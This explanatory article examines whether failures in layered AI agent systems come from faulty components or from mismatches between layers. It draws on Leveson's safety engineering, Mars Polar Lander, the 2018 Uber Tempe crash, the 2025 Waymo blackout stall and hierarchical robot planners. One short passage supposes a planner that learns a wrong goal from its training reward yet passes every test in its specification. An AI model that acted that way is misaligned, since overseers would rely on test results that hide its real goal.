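# Failures in layered AI agent systems: faulty components or mismatches between layers

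## What the layers are, and how to tell a faulty component from a mismatch

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results. Its central component is a model, most often a large language model (a neural network trained on text). Engineers usually combine it with other models, software that assigns tasks to the models, programs that carry out the chosen actions, and rules about what the whole system may do. Each of these is a layer, meaning a part of the system that has its own job and time scale and instructs or supervises the part below it.

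A layered agent system can fail because one component was too weak for its job, or because every component did its job but the jobs did not fit together. A stronger model fixes a weak component but may not fix a mismatch, so the people who run the system have to tell the two apart to decide which repair to spend money on.

### One request through four layers

Companies that sell agent platforms already build them in similar layers. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) compares several of these companies and describes the industry as converging on orchestration and governance as core layers. Kore.ai, for example, separates agent orchestration from the connection to company data and from administrative control.

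A hypothetical hospital robot illustrates the layers. A nurse types, "Bring the insulin for bed 12 to ward 4 before noon." The request goes to an orchestrator, a program that divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. The orchestrator is the main part of the **coordination layer**, the rules and software that determine which agents act, what information each sends to which others, and how to combine the results. The orchestrator sends the request to a language model, which returns an order with fields for drug, patient, place and deadline. The language model is one of several **specialised models**, each with a single job. The robot also has a vision model that recognises packages, people and trolleys, and a planner that proposes routes.

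Before anything moves, the order goes to the **governance layer**, where software checks that this nurse may order insulin, requests a pharmacist's approval, and logs both the check and the approval. The hospital's rules and the law on medicines belong to the same layer, although they change over years while the software responds in seconds. Once the order is approved, the planner draws up a route and the orchestrator passes it to the **real-time control layer**, a motor controller that adjusts the wheels a hundred times a second and brakes for obstacles. In an agent without a body, this layer is the program that executes tool calls, which are a model's requests to run a search, a database query or a command.

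Whatever passes between two layers makes up their interface: a format, a meaning, a timing, and some authority to act.

| Interface | What passes | What the receiving side takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination to governance | An order with drug, dose and patient | The fields match what the nurse meant |
| Governance to coordination | An approval with an expiry time | The approval still holds if the pharmacy swaps the product |
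| Specialised models to coordination | A route, and obstacles with their positions | The obstacles still stand where they stood in the picture |
| Coordination to real-time control | Points along the route and a speed limit | New points arrive before the old ones run out |
| Real-time control to coordination | A status: moving, blocked or done | "Done" means that the ward has the package |

A program can check the middle column, but the right-hand column is harder to check because most of it doesn't appear in any message. For example, a controller that reports "done" once the wheels stop has sent a valid status, even if the insulin is still in the corridor.

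Layers in real systems are rarely so cleanly separated. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats its layers as responsibilities, which need not be separate components as long as people can still inspect and enforce the boundaries that governance depends on. It also places governance around the learned system rather than on top of it, as a shell with one gate for inputs and another for outputs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines its layer more exactly, as one that specifies seven things: the agents with their inputs and outputs, the permitted message routes, who decides what, when agents synchronise, how their outputs combine, when work stops, and what happens after a timeout, a malformed output or a persistent disagreement. If a designer leaves any of these unspecified, it will depend on how the components happen to interact.

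### Component faults, mismatches and misaligned models

Suppose the robot hits a trolley that its vision model failed to detect at two metres in normal light. If the model's specification requires it to detect any trolley within five metres in that light, this is a component fault, which means that a part did not meet its own specification.

Now suppose the vision model found the trolley and correctly reported its position at the moment the picture was taken. The coordination software is allowed up to a second to pass on a message, and it took 0.8 seconds. In that time the trolley, rolling at a metre per second, moved 80 centimetres. The motor controller steered around the position it received, as specified. This is a mismatch between layers, because each part met its own specification but the controller relied on having a current position, which no other part provided. Control engineers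 try to prevent such mismatches with contracts, which state what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when that assumption holds.

Misalignment is a separate problem, in which a model pursues the wrong goal. For example, a planner rewarded in training for punctual deliveries might learn to route the robot through crowded corridors at speed. A mismatch between layers can occur even when no component has a wrong goal. The two problems can also occur together. A planner with a bad goal may pass every test in its specification, and the layers above may rely on that specification as if it covered the goal.

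This distinction depends on each component's specification, which for a trained model is often a rate. A vision model required to find 99 of every 100 trolleys still meets its specification if it misses one. If the controller has no other way to notice a trolley, a collision with the missed one counts as a mismatch, because the controller depended on the model finding every trolley. Some engineers will object to that label, since a better vision model would also have prevented the crash.

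*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Pan and colleagues write that no individual component appears to have failed in isolation, but that depends on what the retrieval software was required to do. If it only had to find relevant documents, it did so and the case is a mismatch, but if it had to find documents still in force, the case is a component fault. They sort AI failures into four levels (technical components, the operating loop, the agent's conduct, and the network with its governance) and accept that a severe incident may span several.

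### Accidents without a broken part

The distinction comes from safety engineering, above all from Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents, caused by the failure of one or more parts, from component interaction accidents, caused by interactions among parts that all meet their requirements. By her definition, a part fails only when it does not meet its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

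Her leading example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The onboard software read the sensors a hundred times a second and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, at which point it was to shut off the descent engines. When the legs unfolded, high above the surface, the jolt made the sensors give a short false signal. In ground tests this signal typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was sure to produce two positive readings. The software stored the false signal as a touchdown.

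About a minute later, the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres and the shutdown logic became active. The software first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position and found none, because the false signal had already ended. But it had kept the earlier touchdown reading in memory, so it shut down the engines. According to the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22. It was designed to land at 2.4. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so the Board reconstructed the sequence from tests on the ground, and it had little doubt about the result.

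In Leveson's reading, noise from the legs was normal and expected, and the software responded to it as required. Making either the legs or the software more reliable would therefore not have changed the outcome.

By contrast, the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter ten weeks earlier was a component fault by the definitions above. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board traced it to a ground software file that did not use metric units, although the specification required them. The error surfaced at the interface between the contractor that supplied the data and the navigators who used it, and people often cite it as the classic misunderstanding between teams. However, where an error surfaces does not determine whether it is a component fault or a mismatch.

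*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* introduces Leveson's general theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system must stay within constraints, such as that train doors never open between stations. Human or automatic controllers enforce these constraints on the level below them and receive feedback from it, in a hierarchy that runs from the machine up to the regulator. Each controller relies on a process model, its picture of the current state of what it controls. Accidents result from inadequate control: an unsafe command, a missing command, a sound command at the wrong time, or one that stops too soon or runs too long. Leveson usually traces component interaction accidents to a process model that no longer matches the process.

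Two of Leveson's cases apply almost directly to layered AI systems. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators took an indicator to mean that a valve had moved, when it showed only that power had reached the valve. A tool that returns "success" when it has only accepted a request has the same defect. In the second case, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The jets had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not reach the older sets in the helicopters. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, in which improving one part can create a mismatch where none existed.

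Safeguards can also be part of a mismatch. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. During a restart, an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor burst, although the protective equipment had worked as designed.

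Researchers have not firmly established how much better STAMP finds such hazards than older methods do. Leveson herself counts very few scientific comparisons. The one she rates highest concerns a fertiliser plant. An expert team there used HAZOP, a standard review of deviations from normal operation, and listed 436 actions but overlooked a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The study started from an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so it was unlikely to favour HAZOP. There is even less evidence for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, to AI systems that slip out of human control, and reports useful results on a very simple control system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the method's usefulness will carry over to AI. It also warns that an analysis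 is valid only within the frame chosen for it, and that a more detailed frame makes it easier to assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

STAMP also makes it hard to tell whether the components or the fit between them caused a failure. It covers component failures too, and an analyst who starts from it will nearly always find inadequate control somewhere above the broken part, whereas a test of cause must be able to give either answer.

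### The substitution test

The obvious test is to replace one part, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the failure goes away. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* bases its own argument on this test, since the claim that layers are separate can be tested only to the extent that someone can vary one layer while holding another fixed.

Suppose a robot has a planner and a motor controller, and its builders can replace either with an ideal version, such as plans written by an expert or a simulator that executes every movement perfectly. They run the same tasks with all four combinations of real and ideal components. The success rates here are invented.

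| | Ordinary controller | Ideal controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary planner** | 40% | 50% |
| **Ideal planner** | 55% | 90% |

The ideal planner alone adds 15 points and the ideal controller alone adds 10. If the gains simply added up, both together would give 65%. They give 90%, so 25 points belong to the combination:

$$90 - 55 - 50 + 40 = 25$$

Builders who had tried only one replacement at a time would have concluded that neither part mattered much.

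Assume that an ideal part never spoils a task that used to succeed. The tasks that improve then fall into four groups: those that need only an ideal planner, those that need only an ideal controller, those that need both, and those that either one would fix. The 25 points equal the share that needs both minus the share that either would fix, so they don't give the size of the mismatch on their own. For example, if either replacement alone would fix the same 5 tasks in 100, then 30 in 100 need both. Separating the two shares requires task-by-task results.

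The prediction of 65% also assumes that the two gains add. When a task needs both a good plan and good execution, multiplying them is at least as natural. The ideal planner raises success by a factor of 1.375 and the ideal controller by 1.25, which together predict 69%. The surplus is then 21 points instead of 25, so the choice between adding and multiplying matters little in this example, but with other numbers it could account for the whole surplus. The surplus is also subject to chance. With 100 independent runs per cell, the 95% margin on the 25 points is about 18 points either way, and with 400 runs per cell it is about 9.

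Two weak parts that fail on the same tasks can produce the same results in the four cells as two adequate parts that do not fit together. To distinguish these cases, the builders need a third substitution, which changes only the interface. They put back the ordinary planner and controller and insert a small adapter between them. The adapter might correct each obstacle's position for the time since the picture was taken, or send the planner the controller's true turning limits in a field that the planner already reads. If success rises from 40% to, say, 62% (also invented), the ordinary parts were good enough for another 22 tasks in 100, and the interface was causing those failures. If success stays near 40%, this adapter has revealed no mismatch and the parts are suspect again, though a different adapter might still reveal one.

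In practice, swapping in an ideal component can also change the interface. An ideal planner, for example, may answer faster or write more regular output than the original. The repeated runs are also expensive, which is one reason researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, the search for the agent, step or interface that caused a failed run.

### Long chains and shared errors

A low success rate on a long task proves neither a fault nor a mismatch. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each right 95% of the time, it completes all ten without error in about 60% of runs:

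$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

No component in that calculation is faulty, and no layers are mismatched. Blaming the interfaces for a 60% success rate therefore requires showing that the steps' success rates, measured separately, predict a higher overall rate.

The multiplication is exact if errors at different steps are independent, but they often are not. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that doesn't require independence. If p is the lowest chance that a step is right, given that all the steps before it were right, then the chance that n steps are all right is at least p to the power n. When p is 95%, this lower bound stays above one half for up to 13 steps. The bound counts only runs without mistakes, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish more tasks than the bound suggests.

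The condition "given that all the steps before it were right" is easy to overlook. Most measurements give each step's average error rate across all runs, which isn't enough to work out how often all the steps succeed. If ten steps each fail in 5% of runs, all ten succeed in 95% of runs when the errors always fall in the same runs, but in only 50% when no two errors fall in the same run. Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. In experiments cited by Li and colleagues, this happened with models that answer without extended reasoning, while the model Qwen3, in its reasoning mode, stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn.

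Shared errors do most harm where one agent checks another. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of faults would together miss 0.25%. If both run on the same model and have the same blind spots, they may together still miss 5%. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model had a strong tendency to fail together, and conclude that a system's reliability can't be calculated by simply multiplying the reliabilities of its components. Shared errors also complicate the substitution test. Replacing one checker with a different model that is no better may raise the system's success rate because the two checkers no longer miss the same faults, and the result will look as if a faulty component had been fixed.

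### One crash, two verdicts

Even a perfect substitution test would leave some cases open, such as Mars Polar Lander. The engineers of the next lander added a line of code that cleared the stored touchdown signal. The Board remarked that, in hindsight, it would have been better not to read the sensors above 40 metres at all. Another possible repair was a filter that ignored such short signals. If the Board has the sequence right, any one of these repairs would have kept the engines running, and each changes a different part of the system. When several repairs would suffice, the test does not identify one of them as the cause, and engineers choose among them based on cost or on who has the authority to make the change.

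The requirements documents make the loss harder to classify. A requirement for the whole spacecraft stated that the sensor data should not be used until 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. Engineers left that sentence out when they wrote the separate requirements for the flight software. The code met the software requirements, and Leveson classifies the loss under component interaction. The Board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented", and the code did fall short of the spacecraft requirements. Leveson and the Board agree on what happened, but a missing requirement can be blamed on the component that lacked it or on the design that failed to pass it down. Calling a failure a fault or a mismatch therefore means little without saying which specification was used to judge it.

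Many AI agents may have no such document. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure first among the challenges of AI reliability. Under Leveson's definition, if nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, any behaviour is acceptable and no part can fail.

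## Driverless cars: the 2018 Tempe crash and the 2025 San Francisco blackout

Driverless cars leave better records than most AI agents, and they contain all four layers. Trained models recognise objects and predict where they will go, planning software uses the results to choose a route, a controller steers and brakes, and people supervise from the driver's seat or remotely. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 and a mass stall of robotaxis in San Francisco in 2025 both have unusually full public accounts.

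### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental driving software, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The crash remains one of the best-documented cases of layers failing together, but it is weak evidence of how well today's cars drive, because Uber replaced much of that software within nine months.

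The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
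|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
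| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software predicted each path by giving the object a label, assuming a typical goal for that label, and combining the goal with the object's earlier positions. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It could not measure a new object's speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stand still. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that the woman would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. It did not predict in either case that she would cross.

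At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. The car had slowed slightly before then, but only because of a planned right turn.

### Which parts met their specifications

The radar detected the woman from about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whether this was a component fault depends on whether Uber required its models to recognise a person pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night. The NTSB treated such errors as expected in software under development and criticised Uber for not managing the risk.

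The path predictor, by contrast, worked as its designers intended. The clearest mismatch in the crash was between the predictor, which needed stable labels to use an object's history, and the classifier, which did not supply them. The sensors had tracked the woman across the road for more than four seconds, but the predictor discarded most of her recorded positions.

The predictor also assigned no goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could project a crossing from her measured speed for as long as the system labeled her a pedestrian. Uber's trainers knew about this hazard, which its software designers had left out, because they prepared operators for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

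Braking also followed the design. Uber defined an emergency as needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a build-up of braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The software gave the operator no signal when the second began, so the design relied on her to notice the danger herself.

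Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. The impact speed would have remained this high largely because Uber limited how fast braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

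The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. These were mismatches between the systems rather than defective parts, and engineers had removed them before the crash by turning one system off. The NTSB found that this left the car worse in some respects at avoiding collisions than an ordinary Volvo.

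The operator did break her specification. Uber banned phones and required her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It cited research showing that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, which Uber relied on one person to do for a whole shift.

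Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked those of the operator in the Tempe crash. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators using phones. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew from two people to one, after a tablet had made it easier to note unusual events. The change let Uber run more cars, but it left no one else in the car to see what the operator was doing.

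It's harder to say whether this governance layer broke a specification, because much of it had none. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and it did not always follow the policies it did have, such as drug tests for operators after a crash. Arizona required no application or safety review from companies that tested with a person in the car. The state relied on Uber to manage the risk, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

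### Several repairs, any of which might have been enough

At Tempe, the substitution test, which replaces one part while holding the rest fixed, implicates several parts rather than one. With an attentive operator, the car would probably have stopped in time, since the NTSB estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to react. With Volvo's braking system switched on, the car would probably have slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her path and walking speed, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which classified her as a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

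None of these results tests an interface between layers on its own. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors and modelled Volvo's system without Uber's radars alongside. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply. That makes the braking result more believable but doesn't show how the two systems would have worked together. Uber's new software combined several changes, including one that kept an object's history when its label changed and another that allowed for jaywalkers. The NTSB doesn't describe the most useful experiment, which would have kept the old classifier, with its unstable labels, and changed only what the predictor did with them.

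The Tempe crash involved a mismatch between layers as well as a faulty component. Software that tracks a woman for 5.6 seconds without ever identifying her as a person is not good enough to drive. With better recognition, the delay, the disabled brakes and the distracted operator would not have mattered that night. A sceptic could reasonably call this a plain component fault, and Uber's simulation supports that view. But Uber had put an operator in the seat because it expected the software to make mistakes, so the test depended on the other layers to catch them. Uber set up the predictor, the brakes and the supervision as if each could rely on something else to do so.

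Uber fixed both the components and the connections between them. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car, and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber resumed tests in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph.

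### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In the San Francisco blackout, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless robotaxis there. The blackout involved no dangerous driving error like the one at Tempe.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, the car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. It waits for the answer, which "usually happens promptly", as Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's regulators of driverless taxis. The company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had just begun operating, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

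The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars handled the outages without notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm. Fortune (2025) described some cars stopped short of intersections with their hazard lights flashing and others stopped in the middle, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

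Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo withheld these figures as trade secrets at a public conference, covered in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and disclosed them three weeks later. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), treat the stops as more than 1,500 separate cars. The count includes cars held up by congestion, so not all of the stops happened at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

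The waits were serious for the emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that the city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

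### How a queue forms when everyone does the job

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived per minute, so the numbers below are invented. None of the seven companies that answered questions from US senator Ed Markey disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Suppose that cars at dark signals send 90 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 60. The backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait until the staff have worked through them:

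$$(90-60)\times 20 = 600 \qquad\qquad \frac{600}{60} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

Every car in this example follows its rule by sending a request and waiting for an answer. The workers also meet their requirement. Suppose 60 are on duty and each answers one request a minute, as required. The cars rely on prompt answers, but the staff can provide them only while no more than 60 requests arrive each minute, and no part of the system guarantees that limit.

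The wait grows by half a minute for every minute the surge lasts, so after four minutes it reaches two minutes, the point at which the regulator starts to count a stop. If requests fell to 30 a minute when the surge ended, the staff would still need 20 minutes to clear the backlog of 600.

Broken traffic signals are usually rare and scattered, so on an ordinary day it isn't obvious that the cars could need more help than the remote staff can give. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need the same help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. That ratio can work well as long as the cars need help at different times.

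The example overstates how many requests could pile up in a long surge. A waiting car cannot reach another dark signal, so 829 cars with one open request each could never have more than 829 requests waiting. But stalled cars also trap the traffic behind them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

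### What Waymo changed

Waymo has added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals spike, so that managers can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. The cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", said Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director of product management, in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers at the March hearing.

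The blackout message comes close to a substitution of the interface alone. The invented queue shows how it compares with hiring more people, if requests arrive at a steady rate:

| Change | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Wait after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 10 minutes |
| A quarter more staff | 90 | 75 | 4 minutes |
| Half as many staff again | 90 | 90 | None |
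| A blackout message that halves requests | 45 | 60 | None |

Either more staff or fewer requests can remove the queue, so the test again does not identify a single cause. It does show that the original staff could have been enough if the cars had received a message about the power cut. For the real evening, this remains a prediction, because Waymo's filing describes the new measures but no rerun of the event with only that message added, and the company also updated the cars' driving software.

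The same cars, with the same software, crossed dark signals from noon onwards without notable problems. Trouble began around 5 pm, when there were more requests than the staff could handle. This favours a mismatch between layers over a faulty component. However, the sun set shortly before 5 pm that day. If darkness lowered the driving software's confidence in what it detected, each dark signal may have produced more requests, and the software would be partly at fault. To separate the two explanations, Waymo would have to publish the number of requests per signal crossed for each hour.

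Critics have good reasons to see weak components here even without that figure. Human drivers cross dark intersections on their own, and a car that needs remote help to do so is less capable in that respect. Its fallback was also poor, because it stood in traffic, where it could block an ambulance. Others blame the remote team. The city supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day work but not for disasters. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

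These criticisms identify real weaknesses, but they establish a component fault only if the part broke a requirement. "Usually promptly" sets no maximum wait and no number of simultaneous requests. If Waymo had an internal rule that remote staff must answer within a minute even during a city-wide power cut, the staff failed to meet it. If the rule covered only normal demand, they met it, and the failure lay in using the same arrangement for a much larger fleet. Waymo's explanation suggests the second case, since the company said it was refining the confirmation rule to match its current scale. This fits what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution, because the fleet grew while the rule that connected it to the remote staff stayed the same.

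California law sets a firmer requirement for a different connection, the phone line between first responders and operators of driverless cars. An act passed in 2024 requires operators, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. After that, a company that keeps an ambulance crew on hold for 53 minutes during a blackout will have broken a specification, whatever caused the delay.

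### The 2026 freeway restriction

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident that month, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Earlier restrictions and corrective measures had failed to prevent incidents like the one at the closure, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency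 vehicles. The company replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. At the March hearing, it had reported that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. That is a large safety benefit, but crash figures don't include blocked ambulances or near misses with road crews. The department has described what the cars did but hasn't given a technical cause. The cars' sensors may have missed the closure, or another layer may have failed to supply information about it.

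## Robots in which a planner directs a motor controller

Researchers who work with robot arms can use a simulator to change one layer of the system, leave the others alone and run the same task hundreds of times, which nobody can do with the San Francisco blackout.

Many of these robots have two levels. A slow vision-language model, which takes in images and text, chooses the next subgoal, such as putting a carrot on a plate. A faster level then moves the arm. It may be a learned policy (a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands) or a motion planner (which calculates a path to a given position).

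One reason to separate the planner from the motor controller is speed. In *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed nine systems on their benchmark, Mind2Act World. The three agents built on large multimodal models took 11 to 36 seconds per call on average, while the six learned policies took 0.08 to 0.5 seconds. Another reason is that learned policies are mostly trained on short, single-goal demonstrations, so something else has to break a long task into pieces.

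Even at the fast level, a learned policy usually predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and carries out several of them before it uses a new image. If a ball starts to roll in the meantime, the policy can't correct the arm until it uses the next image.

### What passes between the levels

Most planners pass down words. *HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on a real robot arm, in which the planner sends short commands and keeps written notes of what has happened so far. VINE (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*) adds a text description of how the scene should look after the subgoal. An earlier system, HAMSTER, passes down a two-dimensional path for the robot's hand. Hi-LeWM (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Gap*) passes down 192 numbers that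 encode what the camera should see, which is closer to a target image.

The upper level also needs a cue for when to send the next subgoal. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for robot arms, compares several such cues. The simplest is a timer. Another is the gripper staying closed for a while and then opening, after which a vision-language model may check the camera image.

| System | What passes down | What comes back | Timing |
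|---|---|---|---|
| HeLM | A command in words | Camera images, in which the upper model looks for events such as a pressed button | The upper model runs once every 10 steps of the policy |
| VINE | A subgoal and the expected scene, both in words | The policy's estimate that the subgoal is done | One plan before the start, then 20 commands a second |
| Hi-LeWM | An encoded target image | The current image, encoded the same way | New subgoals at intervals, or one list per episode |
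| Orchestrator with camera checks in *LADDER* | An instruction to move one object | An opened gripper, then a camera check | 5 or 15 commands a second, depending on the robot |
| GPT-6 Astra in Mind2Act World | A target for a motion tool | A new image, or a refusal from the motion planner | About 11 seconds per call |

An opened gripper shows only that an attempt has ended, and the carrot may be on the plate or on the floor. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island had the same weakness.

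### Subgoals that look good only to the planner

Caselli and colleagues tested Hi-LeWM on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. They started with a single-level planner that searches directly for short movements, kept it unchanged as the lower level, and added an upper level to supply intermediate targets. In the main comparison, the goal was 50 steps ahead, and each success rate is the average of three runs of 50 episodes.

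| Source of the subgoals | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the original single-level planner) | 52.7% |
| Upper level, free search | 38.7% |
| Upper level, search kept close to recorded movements | 48.7% |
| The same, with one list of subgoals followed in order | 64.0% |
| A recorded demonstration that reached the goal | 73.3% |

The same lower level succeeded in 73.3% of episodes with true subgoals, almost twice as often as with generated ones, so the generated subgoals were the main problem. The true subgoals came from later in a successful recording, which no planner could have seen, so even an excellent planner might not reach that rate. The lower level still failed in about a quarter of episodes when the subgoals were right.

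To choose a subgoal, the upper level sampled 1,500 candidate sequences of movements, in a compressed form, and used a learned predictor to estimate where each would lead. It kept the ten predicted to end closest to the goal, sampled again around them, and repeated this for 40 rounds. It then passed the first intermediate state of the best sequence to the lower level as the subgoal.

Caselli and colleagues measured the error in these predictions. For movements from real recordings, it was 0.081 at the first intermediate state and 0.216 at the second. For movements the search chose, it was 0.347 at the first and only 0.011 at the second. The search had found sequences that appeared to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a poor intermediate state, which the lower level then received as its target.

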